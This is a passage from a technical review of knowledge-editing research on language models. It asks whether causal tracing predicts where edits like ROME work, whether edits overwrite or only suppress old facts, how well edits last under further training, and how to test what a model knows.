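Meng and colleagues found some evidence that tracing and editing agree. They tried ROME at different layers and token positions in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and edits in the middle layers carried over best to rephrased prompts. This carry-over peaked at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15, but both peaks are averages over many facts.

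In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether the two also agree for individual facts. They used ROME to edit each of the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J, at nine different layers, including layer 6, the usual choice. They measured success with a rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

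An edit that raises the probability from 20% to 60% scores 50%. Each layer's tracing effect was measured by restoring the MLP outputs of five consecutive layers.

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, almost no more than the choice of layer alone.

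The 94.7% is less informative than it looks. Scores are near the maximum at eight of the nine layers, so most of the variation must come from the last layer. Edits fail there because ROME changes the MLP's output at "Merkel", and there is no more attention after the last layer to carry the change to "is". Scores so close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they measured success on rephrased prompts or similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, another dataset, or a localization method that sets vectors to zero. The high scores are therefore unlikely to fully explain their result.

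They then tested whether tracing predicted success at other editing tasks: erasing the right answer, strengthening it, replacing it with the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject, and forcing the right answer despite that noise. They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers. In every combination, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance in success.

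The last variant, Fact Forcing, is the most similar to tracing and showed the clearest link. With fine-tuning, tracing explained an extra 3% of the variance, compared with at most 1.5% in the other variants. The noise seems to explain the stronger link, since the variants without it gave similar results whether the goal was to raise or lower an answer's probability. Even in Fact Forcing, always editing an early or middle layer would work better than using the tracing result to choose one.

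Erasing a fact can also succeed without changing the weights that store it. This result is more surprising, because removing a fact would seem to require knowing where it is. The task only required the model to make the right answer less probable, and any layer can do that by adding a signal against "German".

### Rival explanations

The table shows four explanations for the mismatch and what each predicts. Some of them could be true together.

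| Explanation | Where edits should work | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing measures the wrong thing | Where the fact really is | A better localization method would identify the best layer to edit |
| The fact has several copies | At any copy, if the new signal outweighs the others | The other copies still support the old answer |
| The edit changes a necessary processing stage | At layers on the fact's computation path | Edits at layers that the path skips would fail |
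| A strong signal overrides the rest | At almost any layer whose output later layers can use | The edited layer's output would be unusually large |

Hase and colleagues favour a version of the first explanation, in which tracing finds the vectors that carry the information but not the weights that can be changed to alter the answer. The small improvement in Fact Forcing fits this view. But the localization method that zeroes vectors did no better, and a study of a different behaviour suggests that the problem is not specific to tracing.

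Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 7B. They first used an existing method that finds the 16 attention heads (out of 1,024) whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each head's output. This made the model's answers more truthful and worked much better at these heads than at random ones, which looked like good evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness.

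They then replaced the fixed vectors with the best change they could find by training. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as training all the heads, but editing random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five matched the full training result, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The original advantage had come mostly from a poor way of editing the other heads, although the chosen heads kept a small lead on multiple-choice scores. Truthfulness is a broad tendency rather than a single fact, so the result may not apply exactly to a fact like Merkel's mother tongue. But ROME also optimizes its value for whichever layer it edits, and it succeeds at almost every layer.

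Redundant copies alone cannot explain why edits succeed, and they make that success harder to explain. Suppose two layers each add 4 to the score for "German", and an edit makes one of them add 4 to the score for "French" instead, so the two answers tie. "French" wins only if the edited layer adds more than 4, which is the override explanation again.

Hase and colleagues propose a related idea, that many layers *could* store a fact but only some do. They acknowledge, though, that where information enters should matter, because later layers depend on receiving the right input and reordering a transformer's layers can badly damage the model. Meng and colleagues, however, had cited earlier work in which reordering layers changed a model's behaviour very little.

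Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds because it changes a step that the model needs in order to process the subject's name, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. This would explain why editing one layer can be enough, since later steps on a path work from the output of earlier ones. But they did not edit any weights, so they have not tested the idea directly. In its strict form, the idea also fits poorly with the 2023 results, in which ROME worked in GPT-J at every tested layer from 1 to 25. The main computation paths in Llama and Qwen usually ended in the first third of the network, although these are different models and the alternative paths went deeper. A direct test would edit the same fact at layers on its path and at layers that the path skips.

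### Evidence for a strong signal

The override explanation has the most direct support. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens to compare how the parts of a model contribute to an answer before and after an edit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed 4.55 to the logit of the new answer, about 35 times the baseline of 0.13. Attention contributions rose sharply in the following layers. The later MLPs contributed roughly as much for edited facts as for original ones, which suggests that the edit suppresses the old fact rather than erasing it. MEMIT edits showed the same pattern.

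After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL also gave the new answers an average probability of 87%, whereas it had given the original answers only 4.5% before editing. This follows from ROME's second step, which maximizes the new answer's probability instead of stopping once it exceeds the original answer's.

The results were less striking for Llama 3.2 3B, where the signal at the edited layer was only modestly larger than normal and attention contributions did not jump until layers 19–21. The average probability rose about eightfold, but only to 0.02%. In this model, the edit seems to depend more on how later attention amplifies the signal than on the signal's initial size.

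Holmov and colleagues also found weight positions in the edited matrix that edits to different facts share. When they disabled these positions during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Most edits therefore seem to rely on the same mechanism, although disabling part of a matrix could also make editing harder in general.

Repeated edits make the signal stronger still. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that the norm of the edited matrices in GPT-2 XL, a measure of their overall size, grew under all four editing methods it tested, while the other matrices stayed the same. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) measured the effect on the vectors that layers produce in Llama 3 8B. After many edits with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, layer 8 accounted for 7% of the total norm, up from 1%. The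 paper calls this "importance hacking" because the edited layers gain influence over the final vector while the other layers lose it. These measurements come from long series of edits, so they are weaker evidence about why a single edit works.

An edit can also succeed by opening a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen inside an MLP. One direction in the MLP's coefficients may differ between "Merkel" and "Gates" but have no effect, because the second matrix maps it to zero. Another may be able to change the answer but have the same value for both names, so it is normally dormant. Their combination is

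$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

Suppose the two names differ by 2 along the disconnected direction and by 0 along the dormant one. Patching the value along $v$ from one run into the other shifts the coefficient along each direction by 1. Only the shift along the dormant direction changes the answer. The MLP then appears to hold the fact, although neither direction linked the name to the answer before the patch.

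Makelov and colleagues proved that such a patch implies a roughly equivalent rank-one edit, which they offer as an explanation for the 2023 mismatch. A rank-one edit can connect a name to an answer in a layer that had no such connection, so the layer needs only an input that identifies the subject and an output that later layers respond to. Their argument does not show how often ROME edits work this way.

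### Writing facts into different depths

Even if many layers can take a new fact, the choice of layers may still matter. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LSTMem* on Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 24 layers. They wrote new facts into layers 1–8, 9–16 or 17–24 using LoRA, which trains a small addition to existing matrices. Each group of layers had 835,584 trainable parameters and the same training procedure, so only the depth differed.

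They edited 19,086 facts in groups of up to 512, starting each group from the original model. They trained each fact for eight steps and tested it immediately afterwards. The table shows how often the model produced the new answer's tokens for the original question and for a rephrased one, and how often it still answered an unrelated question correctly. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three rates.

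| Edited layers | Original question | Rephrased question | Unrelated question | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 56.89% | 51.57% | 94.40% | 63.08 |
| 9–16 | 63.15% | 60.06% | 92.70% | 69.33 |
| 17–24 | 64.81% | 63.64% | 74.60% | 67.34 |

Recall of new facts improved with depth, mostly between the early and middle bands. Moving from the middle to the late band improved recall by only 2–4 points and lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by 18 points. The middle band therefore had the best overall score. Five of the 114 training runs failed and were repeated with another random seed, but counting the failed runs instead did not change the order of the bands.

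The interference is probably worse than these figures show, because Shi and colleagues measured it with the same question whose answer training had rewarded the model for keeping. In all three bands, interference may have been greater for facts that training did not protect in this way. The test came straight after each edit, so it also does not show how long the model kept the new facts.

ROME's results in GPT-2 XL differ in that success on rephrased prompts peaked in the middle layers instead of continuing to rise. This may be because the methods act at different places. ROME makes its change at the subject's name, and a late layer has few layers above it to pass that change on to later words. Shi and colleagues trained the attention matrices rather than the MLPs, and the training could use any position, including the last word of the prompt, where a late layer can raise an answer's score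 directly. That could also explain the interference, because a change so close to the output may raise the new answer's score for other questions too.

### What a successful edit shows about storage

A successful edit can reveal little about where a fact is stored. In GPT-J, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the starting vector of each token. It therefore computes the same key for all names that end in the same token, and can't hold a fact about one of those people and not the others. Yet ROME's average rewrite score in this layer was above 96%.

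A successful edit shows that the layer can produce the new answer and that later layers will use its output. If the edit also leaves answers about similar subjects unchanged, the layer's input must distinguish the edited subject from the similar ones. Neither result shows whether the layer stored the old fact or how many copies the model has. A failed edit is equally ambiguous, as the last layer of GPT-J shows.

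Editing could provide better evidence of where a fact is stored if researchers compared locations more strictly. Following Wang and Veitch, they would compare the suspected location with random ones, using equally well-optimized edits at each. They would also have to limit what an edit can do. An edit that can only remove what a layer already contributes for Merkel, without adding a signal for "French" or against "German", should work only where the model's answer depends on that contribution. Such an edit is close to an ablation, so a second copy of the fact or self-repair could still hide its effect.

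## Whether an edit removes the old fact

After a successful edit, the model answers "French", but this doesn't show whether the link from Merkel to German is gone. The edit may have overwritten the link, so that nothing in the model supports "German" any longer, or suppressed it, so that the model still holds the link but gives "French" a higher score.

ROME could overwrite the old fact or only outweigh it, depending on how the model stored the fact. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the edited layer stopped supporting "German" altogether. This overwrites the fact if no other layer supports "German". If another layer does, the old fact remains in the model, but the stronger signal for "French" outweighs it.

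The two possibilities predict different results in four kinds of test.

| Test | After overwriting | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question or add context | If the new answer fails, the old one has no special advantage | The old answer returns when the new signal is weak |
| Ask a two-hop question that needs the fact | The model never uses the old fact | The model may use a surviving copy at the right depth |
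| Train the model further on unrelated text | If the edit fades, the old answer has no special advantage | If the edit fades, the old answer returns |
| Disable part of the edit | The old answer has no special advantage | The old answer returns |

Restoring all the original weights is not a useful test, because it brings the old answer back in both cases.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues disabled part of each ROME edit by training a mask that sets some weights of the edited matrix to zero and leaves the others as edited. They trained the mask to make the old answer more probable than the new one while keeping the model's output close to that of the unedited model, with a penalty for zeroing more than 10% of the weights. Each edit had its own edited matrix, but they used the same mask for all of them, so the mask could not be tailored to any one edit.

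The team trained a separate mask for each model and editing method. They trained the ROME masks on 3,000 single edits. They trained the MEMIT masks on 1,000 facts edited together, and these masks covered only the last of the edited layers. The table shows the results for edits not used in training.

| Edit | Weights removed from the masked matrix | Old answer more probable than new | Top prediction same as before the edit |
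|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The masks also did little general damage. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits raised the average perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. The largest increase in perplexity from a mask was from 10.8 to 12.5, in Llama after MEMIT edits.

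The percentages for Llama are weaker evidence about facts than they appear, because the old answers had an average probability of only about 0.002% before any editing. The mask therefore often restored a preference between two unlikely words, and when the top prediction matched the unedited model's, it was often not the fact in question.

The training and test facts came from the same ten relations, so a mask might have learned to favour answers that are often correct for those relations, such as widely spoken languages. To check, the team applied the ROME masks to 1,000 edits from ten other relations. In GPT-2 XL, the old answer beat the new one in 77% of cases, almost as often as for the original relations. In Llama, it did so in only 59% of cases, compared with 79% for the original relations. Using the same relations for training and testing therefore matters little in GPT-2 XL but may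 matter a good deal in Llama. The paper reports this check only for these two masks.

Holmov and colleagues attribute the results to excess attention, in which later attention layers carry too much of the edited layer's strong signal to the final position, so this signal outweighs the old fact, which the model still encodes. The masks removed the late rise in attention's contribution to the answer. In Llama, they also removed a rise in the MLPs' contribution in layers 20–22, which suggests that those MLPs had been responding to the attention output.

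However, the team measured how much the attention outputs raised the answer's score, not which words the heads attended to. A head that attends to the same words as before will still add more to the score if the vector it copies carries a stronger signal. The "excess attention" may therefore come from heads that attend normally but copy an overly strong signal.

The masked weights are the shared positions mentioned earlier, and most ROME edits fail without them. This finding held across relation types, but it is about how edits succeed and doesn't show whether the old fact survives them.

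### Where the recovered answer comes from

One mask can't contain the old answers to thousands of questions that weren't in its training data, so information about those answers must have survived the edits. It could have survived in other layers, which would mean the model had stored the fact more than once or in several parts. It could also have survived in the edited matrix, because ROME adds its change to the old weights rather than replacing them.

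Suppose that only one layer links Merkel to German, and that Merkel's key is $(1, 1)$. As before, the first output supports "German" and the second supports "French". Suppose also that ROME's statistics about other keys lead it to change only the first column of the matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}-2&2\\6&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat{W}_{\text{masked}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

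The original output is (4, 0), so the model answers "German". After the edit, the output is (0, 6), and the answer is "French". If a mask then sets the two changed weights to zero, the output is (2, 0), and the answer is "German" again. No other layer supports this answer. It returns because half of the old link was still in the column that ROME did not change.

The paper's appendix compares the learned masks with simpler ways of removing weights, which helps to narrow down where the old answer comes from. Removing the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most reversed over 90% of edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama. The toy example predicts this, but it would also happen if the old answer came from other layers. When the team removed weights in larger blocks, such as whole columns, the share of edits reversed rose roughly in proportion to the share of weights removed, reaching 90% only when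 90–100% of the matrix was gone.

Each of these tests had two versions, one that set the removed weights to zero and one that restored their original values. The second version trivially brings the old answer back at 100%. If the version with zeros also reached 90%, the old answer must have come mainly from other layers by then, because a matrix of zeros can't supply it.

The tests with larger blocks also suggest that removing an arbitrary 10% of a matrix would reverse few edits, so the effect of the learned masks seems to depend on which weights they remove. Random masks of the same size would be a better control, but none of the comparisons used them.

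How the masks work is less clear. In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the weights they removed were among those ROME had changed most, and the average change at the removed positions was smaller than elsewhere in the matrix. The masks therefore didn't simply remove the edit. They may have changed how the old weights respond, in which case masking would be a second trained intervention that counteracts the edit.

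A more direct test would be to switch off the edited MLP's whole output at "Merkel". This would remove both the edit and whatever remained of the old link in that layer. If "German" came back, it would have to be from another part of the model.

There is also weaker evidence that the old answer remains easy to recover after an edit. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the old answer among GPT-J's ten most likely next tokens for 46% of edited facts. But a question about someone's mother tongue makes most common languages fairly likely, so "German" could be among the top ten even if the model had lost its link between Merkel and German.

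### Prompts that bring the old answer back

A model can also return to the old answer while the edit is fully in place. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. After Llama 3 8B was edited to name Donald Trump as the president of the United States, it completed "The President of the United States is" with his name. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before that prompt, the model answered "Joe Biden".

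After ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the old answer in 55% of cases when a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer came before the prompt, 62% when the old answer was repeated several times before it, and 38% when a question containing the old fact came before it. For AlphaEdit, the corresponding figures were 73%, 68% and 35%.

These results can't be used to estimate how often edits fail in general, because the researchers kept only the cases in which the added text had brought back the old answer. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT or MEND (a method that trains a second network to compute the weight changes).

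The added text also names or describes the old answer, so the model may take "Joe Biden" from the prompt rather than from its weights. The internal measurements fit this explanation. At the end of the subject's name, the old answer ranked below the new one throughout the early layers, so the added text did not make the model rebuild the old fact there. The old answer entered mainly at the final position, through certain heads in later layers. Switching off those heads in Llama after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36%, but raised the new answer's only from 16% to 21%. Ortu and colleagues had found that heads in the middle and upper layers similarly copy false answers from the prompt.

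A control could separate the two sources. If "Is Emmanuel Macron the President of the U.S.?" made the model answer "Emmanuel Macron" just as often, the effect would not show whether the model still stored the old fact.

Xie and colleagues also studied unlearning, which tries to remove information from a model without adding a replacement. They trained strings of tokens that, when added to a question, made a Llama model give answers that unlearning had apparently removed. This is better evidence that the old fact survives, because the prompt doesn't have to include the answer, although a string trained to produce a particular answer may help to supply it. The analysis covered only 50 questions, all chosen because the method had worked on them.

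### Choosing between the old and new answers

Gu, Huang and colleagues (*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, 2026) edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B with three methods, then asked the model to choose between its original answer and the new one. The prompt contained both answers, so neither had an advantage just for being mentioned. The team calls it "surface compliance" when the model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it. To see whether an edit can itself be undone, they then replaced the new answers with false ones, and finally edited the first new answers back in.

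| Model | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer | Chooses it after the third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% | – |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 34.2% |

AlphaEdit changed both the model's written answers and its choices. The other two methods changed mostly the written answers and left the choices close to those of the unedited model.

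Gu and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that the model's memory has not really changed, but task-specific storage would produce the same gap. If different weights support open and multiple-choice questions, as Elhelo and colleagues argue, an edit could overwrite the fact for one format but not the other. The old fact would then survive because the edit never reached it, not because a stronger signal suppressed it.

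In the third round, no method matched its first-round result, although the target answers were the same. The researchers attribute this to residues of the earlier edits. If so, an edit doesn't fully overwrite even another edit. General damage from 3,000 changes to the model could also have contributed.

In the same study, the unedited model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time, but 88.5% of the time when it was given a passage supporting that answer. A prompt can therefore strongly influence the model's choice without any change to its weights, which is another reason for caution about prompts that bring an old answer back.

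### How long edits last

Further training can weaken an edit even when the training text mentions neither the old answer nor the new one. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025), the training text contained none of the key words from the edited facts or from a comparison set of unedited facts. After this training, Llama 3 8B still gave 37% of the answers that ROME had introduced, compared with 82% of the answers for unedited facts. Editing had already reduced recall of the unedited facts from 100% to about 80%, and further training changed it little. With MALMEN, which also uses a second network to compute the changes, edited and unedited facts lasted about equally well.

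The researchers also edited layer 10 of GPT-2 XL and then trained only five consecutive layers at a time. Training the layers around layer 10 damaged the edited facts most, while unedited facts lasted about equally well whichever five layers were trained. One possible explanation is that an edit is concentrated in one layer, while original facts are spread over many. Original facts might also last longer because the model learned them from many differently worded texts.

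When an edited fact faded during further training, the old answer rarely came back. In one example, GPT-2 XL originally answered that Microsoft had developed Windows Mobile 6.5. After an edit with ROME, it gave Apple a probability of 99%. After two rounds of further training, its most likely answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME erases old knowledge well.

This is the best evidence here against simple suppression, although it comes from 50 edited facts. However, ROME's new value may lower the score of "Microsoft" as well as raise that of "Apple". If further training weakens the increase for "Apple" faster than the decrease for "Microsoft", the model will name a related company while "Microsoft" remains suppressed.

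*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found more variation across 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training. In Llama 2, LoRA training reduced the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from 93% to 50%. In GPT-J, training all the weights barely changed the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits, which fell from 99.1% to 98.7%.

In another test, the team used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to Llama 2, after which the new answer was always more probable than the old one. The new answer stayed more probable for 91% of the facts when the team then trained all layers, 58% when it trained only the edited layers, and 60% when it trained only the unedited layers. Training only some of the layers therefore made the old answer more probable again in about 40% of cases, which is more than one would expect if the edits had overwritten the old facts.

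The old answer can rank above the new one without becoming the model's top answer. One edit changed the French engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after further training the model answered "London". In another example, the model returned to its original answer, "India". Cheng and colleagues don't report how common each outcome was.

Training only the unedited layers damaged the edits nearly as much as training the edited layers, even though it left the edited weights unchanged. An edit therefore also depends on the layers around it. Wen and Zhang, by contrast, preserved ROME edits in GPT-2 XL by training only the layers after layer 40. The results may differ because those layers are far from the edit, or because the two studies used different models and editing methods.

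### Two-hop questions and edits at several depths

If a model stores a fact in both early and late layers, editing an early layer could leave the model using the late copy for questions that need the fact as their second step. The new fact would also be stored too early to be of much use for those questions. He and colleagues tested this second problem by using ROME to edit GPT-J at different depths.

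One of their examples asks for the country that contains the world's tallest building. Editing the first step to make the Eiffel Tower the tallest building should change the answer to "France". Editing the second step to put the Burj Khalifa in Spain should change it to "Spain". The researchers also tried "redundant editing", which computes a separate ROME edit for each of several layers and then applies them all. Specificity, in the last column, was measured on other facts. It is the share of similar subjects for which the model still preferred the right answer after an edit.

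| Edited layers | Correct, new fact first | Correct, new fact second | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5 and 20 | 27.5% | 6.4% | 60.8% |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 25.4% | 16.2% | 38.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The single-layer results fit the depth argument. An early edit worked better when the new fact was needed for the first step, and a late edit worked better when it was needed for the second. Late edits also carried over less well to rephrased questions. ROME identifies the subject by its key, and the similarity between the keys for the original and rephrased questions fell from about 0.80 in layer 5 to 0.50 in layer 25. After an edit in layer 20, the model gave the new first-step fact in answer to only 32% of rephrased direct questions, compared with 93% after an edit in layer 5.

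Edits in six layers raised the average two-hop accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. He and colleagues attribute the gain to better recall of rephrased facts and more possible reasoning chains. But the whole gain came from questions in which the new fact was second, where the expected answer is the edited answer itself. A model that now places many buildings in Spain would get the example right without looking up two facts. Specificity fell to 17%, so the spread of the edited answer to other subjects probably explains part of the gain. The results for layers 5 and 20 also fit poorly with the depth argument, since adding an early copy to the late one lowered accuracy on questions with the new fact second from 10.0% to 6.4%.

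The stronger signal caused a different error when the new fact came first. The model often stopped at the intermediate answer, "Eiffel Tower", instead of going on to "France". With six edited layers, 55.8% of the model's correct answers appeared only when the researchers excluded the intermediate answer, compared with 3.2% in the unedited model. The generated text also became much more repetitive.

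These failures don't show whether the old fact survived. If a wrong answer was the old one, here the United Arab Emirates, that would suggest the edit suppressed the old fact rather than removed it, but the study doesn't report how often this happened.

Other methods coordinate the early and late changes. IFMET (2024) uses multi-hop prompts to edit both shallow and deep MLP layers. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces JEEP, which changes low layers at the end of the subject's name and high layers at the final position. The team chose these regions by using the logit lens to track the old and new answers through LLaMA-7B. In the low layers, the old answer rose in rank at the subject while the new one hardly moved. In the middle layers, both rose at the final position. In the high layers, the old answer gained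 probability while the new one fell back.

JEEP calculates both changes together and limits their size to keep them from conflicting. After 10,000 edits, its overall scores were 0.3–1.9 points higher than those of the best competing method, depending on the model and dataset. In LLaMA-7B on CounterFact, it scored 85.9, compared with 84.1 for a version that edited only the low layers and 66.3 for one that edited only the high layers. When the researchers calculated the two changes separately, the score was 83.3, slightly lower than for editing the low layers alone. Adding a second set of edits can therefore reduce performance if it doesn't take account of the first. The evaluation included no two-hop questions, so it doesn't show whether editing the high layers would have helped with them.

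## How to test what a model knows

An edited model can complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "French" and still pick "German" from a list. Whether it "knows" the old fact depends on what the tester is trying to establish. A test can support four different claims:

- The model states the fact when someone asks in one particular way.
- The model gives or uses the fact across many forms of question.
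- Researchers can read the fact from the model's internal states.
- The fact is absent from the weights.

A single prompt can show whether the model states the fact in answer to that prompt. Testing for consistency requires a range of questions, and reading internal states requires access to the model's vectors. The claim that the fact is absent from the model covers every possible prompt and every set of weights, so no number of failed tests can prove it, although one success would refute it.

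If a model stores a fact at several sites, a few questions are not a fair sample, because an edit can change one site and leave the others intact. They would be a fair sample if each fact had one main site, since everything that depended on it would fail together. An edit that overwrites only the weights used for sentence completion will pass every completion test, even if the old fact remains at other sites. Trying a thousand more wordings would add little, because they all rely on the same weights.

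Even a model without the fact would give "German" a probability above zero, because Merkel's name alone makes German a good guess. The best way to judge whether a model lacks a fact is therefore to compare it with a model that never learned that fact. Researchers can usually make such a model only for invented facts.

### Generating a fact and recognizing it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked separately whether models could produce a fact and whether they could judge it. They invented 150 facts (for example, that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease), wrote ten training sentences for each, and fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on them. They tested generation by asking for the cure, and verification by asking whether a proposed cure was right. The verification score averages the accuracy on true and false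 statements, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

In all eight models, verification improved before generation. At one stage it was well above chance while generation was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training. When the team then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification fell more slowly and levelled off higher. Studies that test only generation may therefore overstate how much a model has forgotten. This could apply to Wen and Zhang's finding that old answers rarely return when an edit fades, because a model that no longer produces "German" may still recognize it.

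Verification may also require less knowledge. The paper's example of a false statement is that Hoibalbali is a cure for malaria. A model could reject this and accept the true statement just by detecting which two names had appeared together in training.

The team then replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. The models began giving the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but they accepted both as correct. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state, and point out that no training sentence marked the old answer as now wrong.

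A model can accept both the old and new answers without storing them separately. Suppose that one set of weights gives the old answer a score of 6 and the new one a score of 9, and that the model accepts any answer that scores above 4. It will produce the new answer, because generation picks the highest score, but it will accept both when asked about each separately. The result still shows that an update can pass a generation test while the old fact remains in the model.

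The researchers also tested commercial models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, for a verification score of 84%. Part of this difference comes from guessing. If a model recognizes only the share $p$ of facts that it can generate and guesses on the rest, its verification score will be

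$$p + \frac{1-p}{2}$$

With $p$ at 50%, that is 75%, so GPT-5.4 did recognize some scores that it couldn't produce.

Averaged over all three kinds of fact, however, guessing alone could account for almost the whole gap between generation and verification. GPT-5.4 scored 45% on generation and 73% on verification, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and 83%. The formula predicts verification scores of 72.5% and 82.5%. In these averages, poor judgement on some facts may offset a real gap on others.

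To look for the multi-verse state in real data, the team used the weekly Billboard song chart. The odds that a model rejected a wrong song for a given rank were roughly 40% lower if the song had held that rank in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. However, an old chart is still correct for its own week, so the models may have confused the dates.

### Facts that a model stores but does not retrieve

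*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tries to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones without looking inside the model. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, the researchers gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. The model counted as having encoded the fact if it could either continue the text correctly or answer a question placed after it. It counted as knowing the fact if it could answer all four questions asked without that text, two about the object and two about the subject. The model passed a task if more than half of the gradable responses among its eight attempts were correct.

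GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. With reasoning, they still failed on 11–12%. Failed retrieval accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and a larger share of stronger models' errors.

The scoring rules exaggerate this contrast. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task, whether or not it sees the article, and the results are independent. It will pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time, but all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time. The results for a single fact are surely correlated, which makes the effect smaller. Still, some of the reported retrieval failures may be ordinary inconsistency.

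Other results from the study are less open to this objection. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject. In multiple-choice questions, asking for the subject was no harder than asking for the object for any of the 13 models. So the models could often recognize the subject when they couldn't produce it. With reasoning, the models also recovered a far larger share of the encoded facts than of the others, which suggests that the encoding test measures something real.

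Small models lack many facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts tested, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. Most experiments on where facts are stored used models in this size range, so a wrong answer in those studies is more likely than a wrong answer from GPT-5 to mean that the model lacks the fact.

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, show mathematically how a stored fact can become inaccessible. Their simplified model learns each fact through a few phrasings of the relation, such as "was born in" and "comes from". Fine-tuning on questions then links the question format to the phrasings used for the fine-tuning facts. Other facts become accessible if they share enough of those phrasings. If there are 1,000 phrasings and each fact uses two, fine-tuning on 100 facts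 can cover at most 200, so a fact learned through two of the others may stay in the weights but be impossible to retrieve with a question. Experiments with GPT-2 and a small Llama model followed the predicted trends.

A test that takes only one answer per question can also miss a fact that the model produces only occasionally. If the right answer has probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. At 1% per attempt, the chance of seeing it in 100 attempts is 63%. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question from three models, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one right answer in every case, and nearly doubled it in some cases. This measure also counts lucky guesses, so the researchers chose many of their questions from types with a large number of possible answers.

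Reasoning can also lead a model away from a fact it has stored. The team checked the statements in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning against web searches. On one set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every statement was correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. On an easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably lead to both more false statements and more wrong answers, so the team also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false statements were still right less often, although sampling noise could have produced part of this difference.

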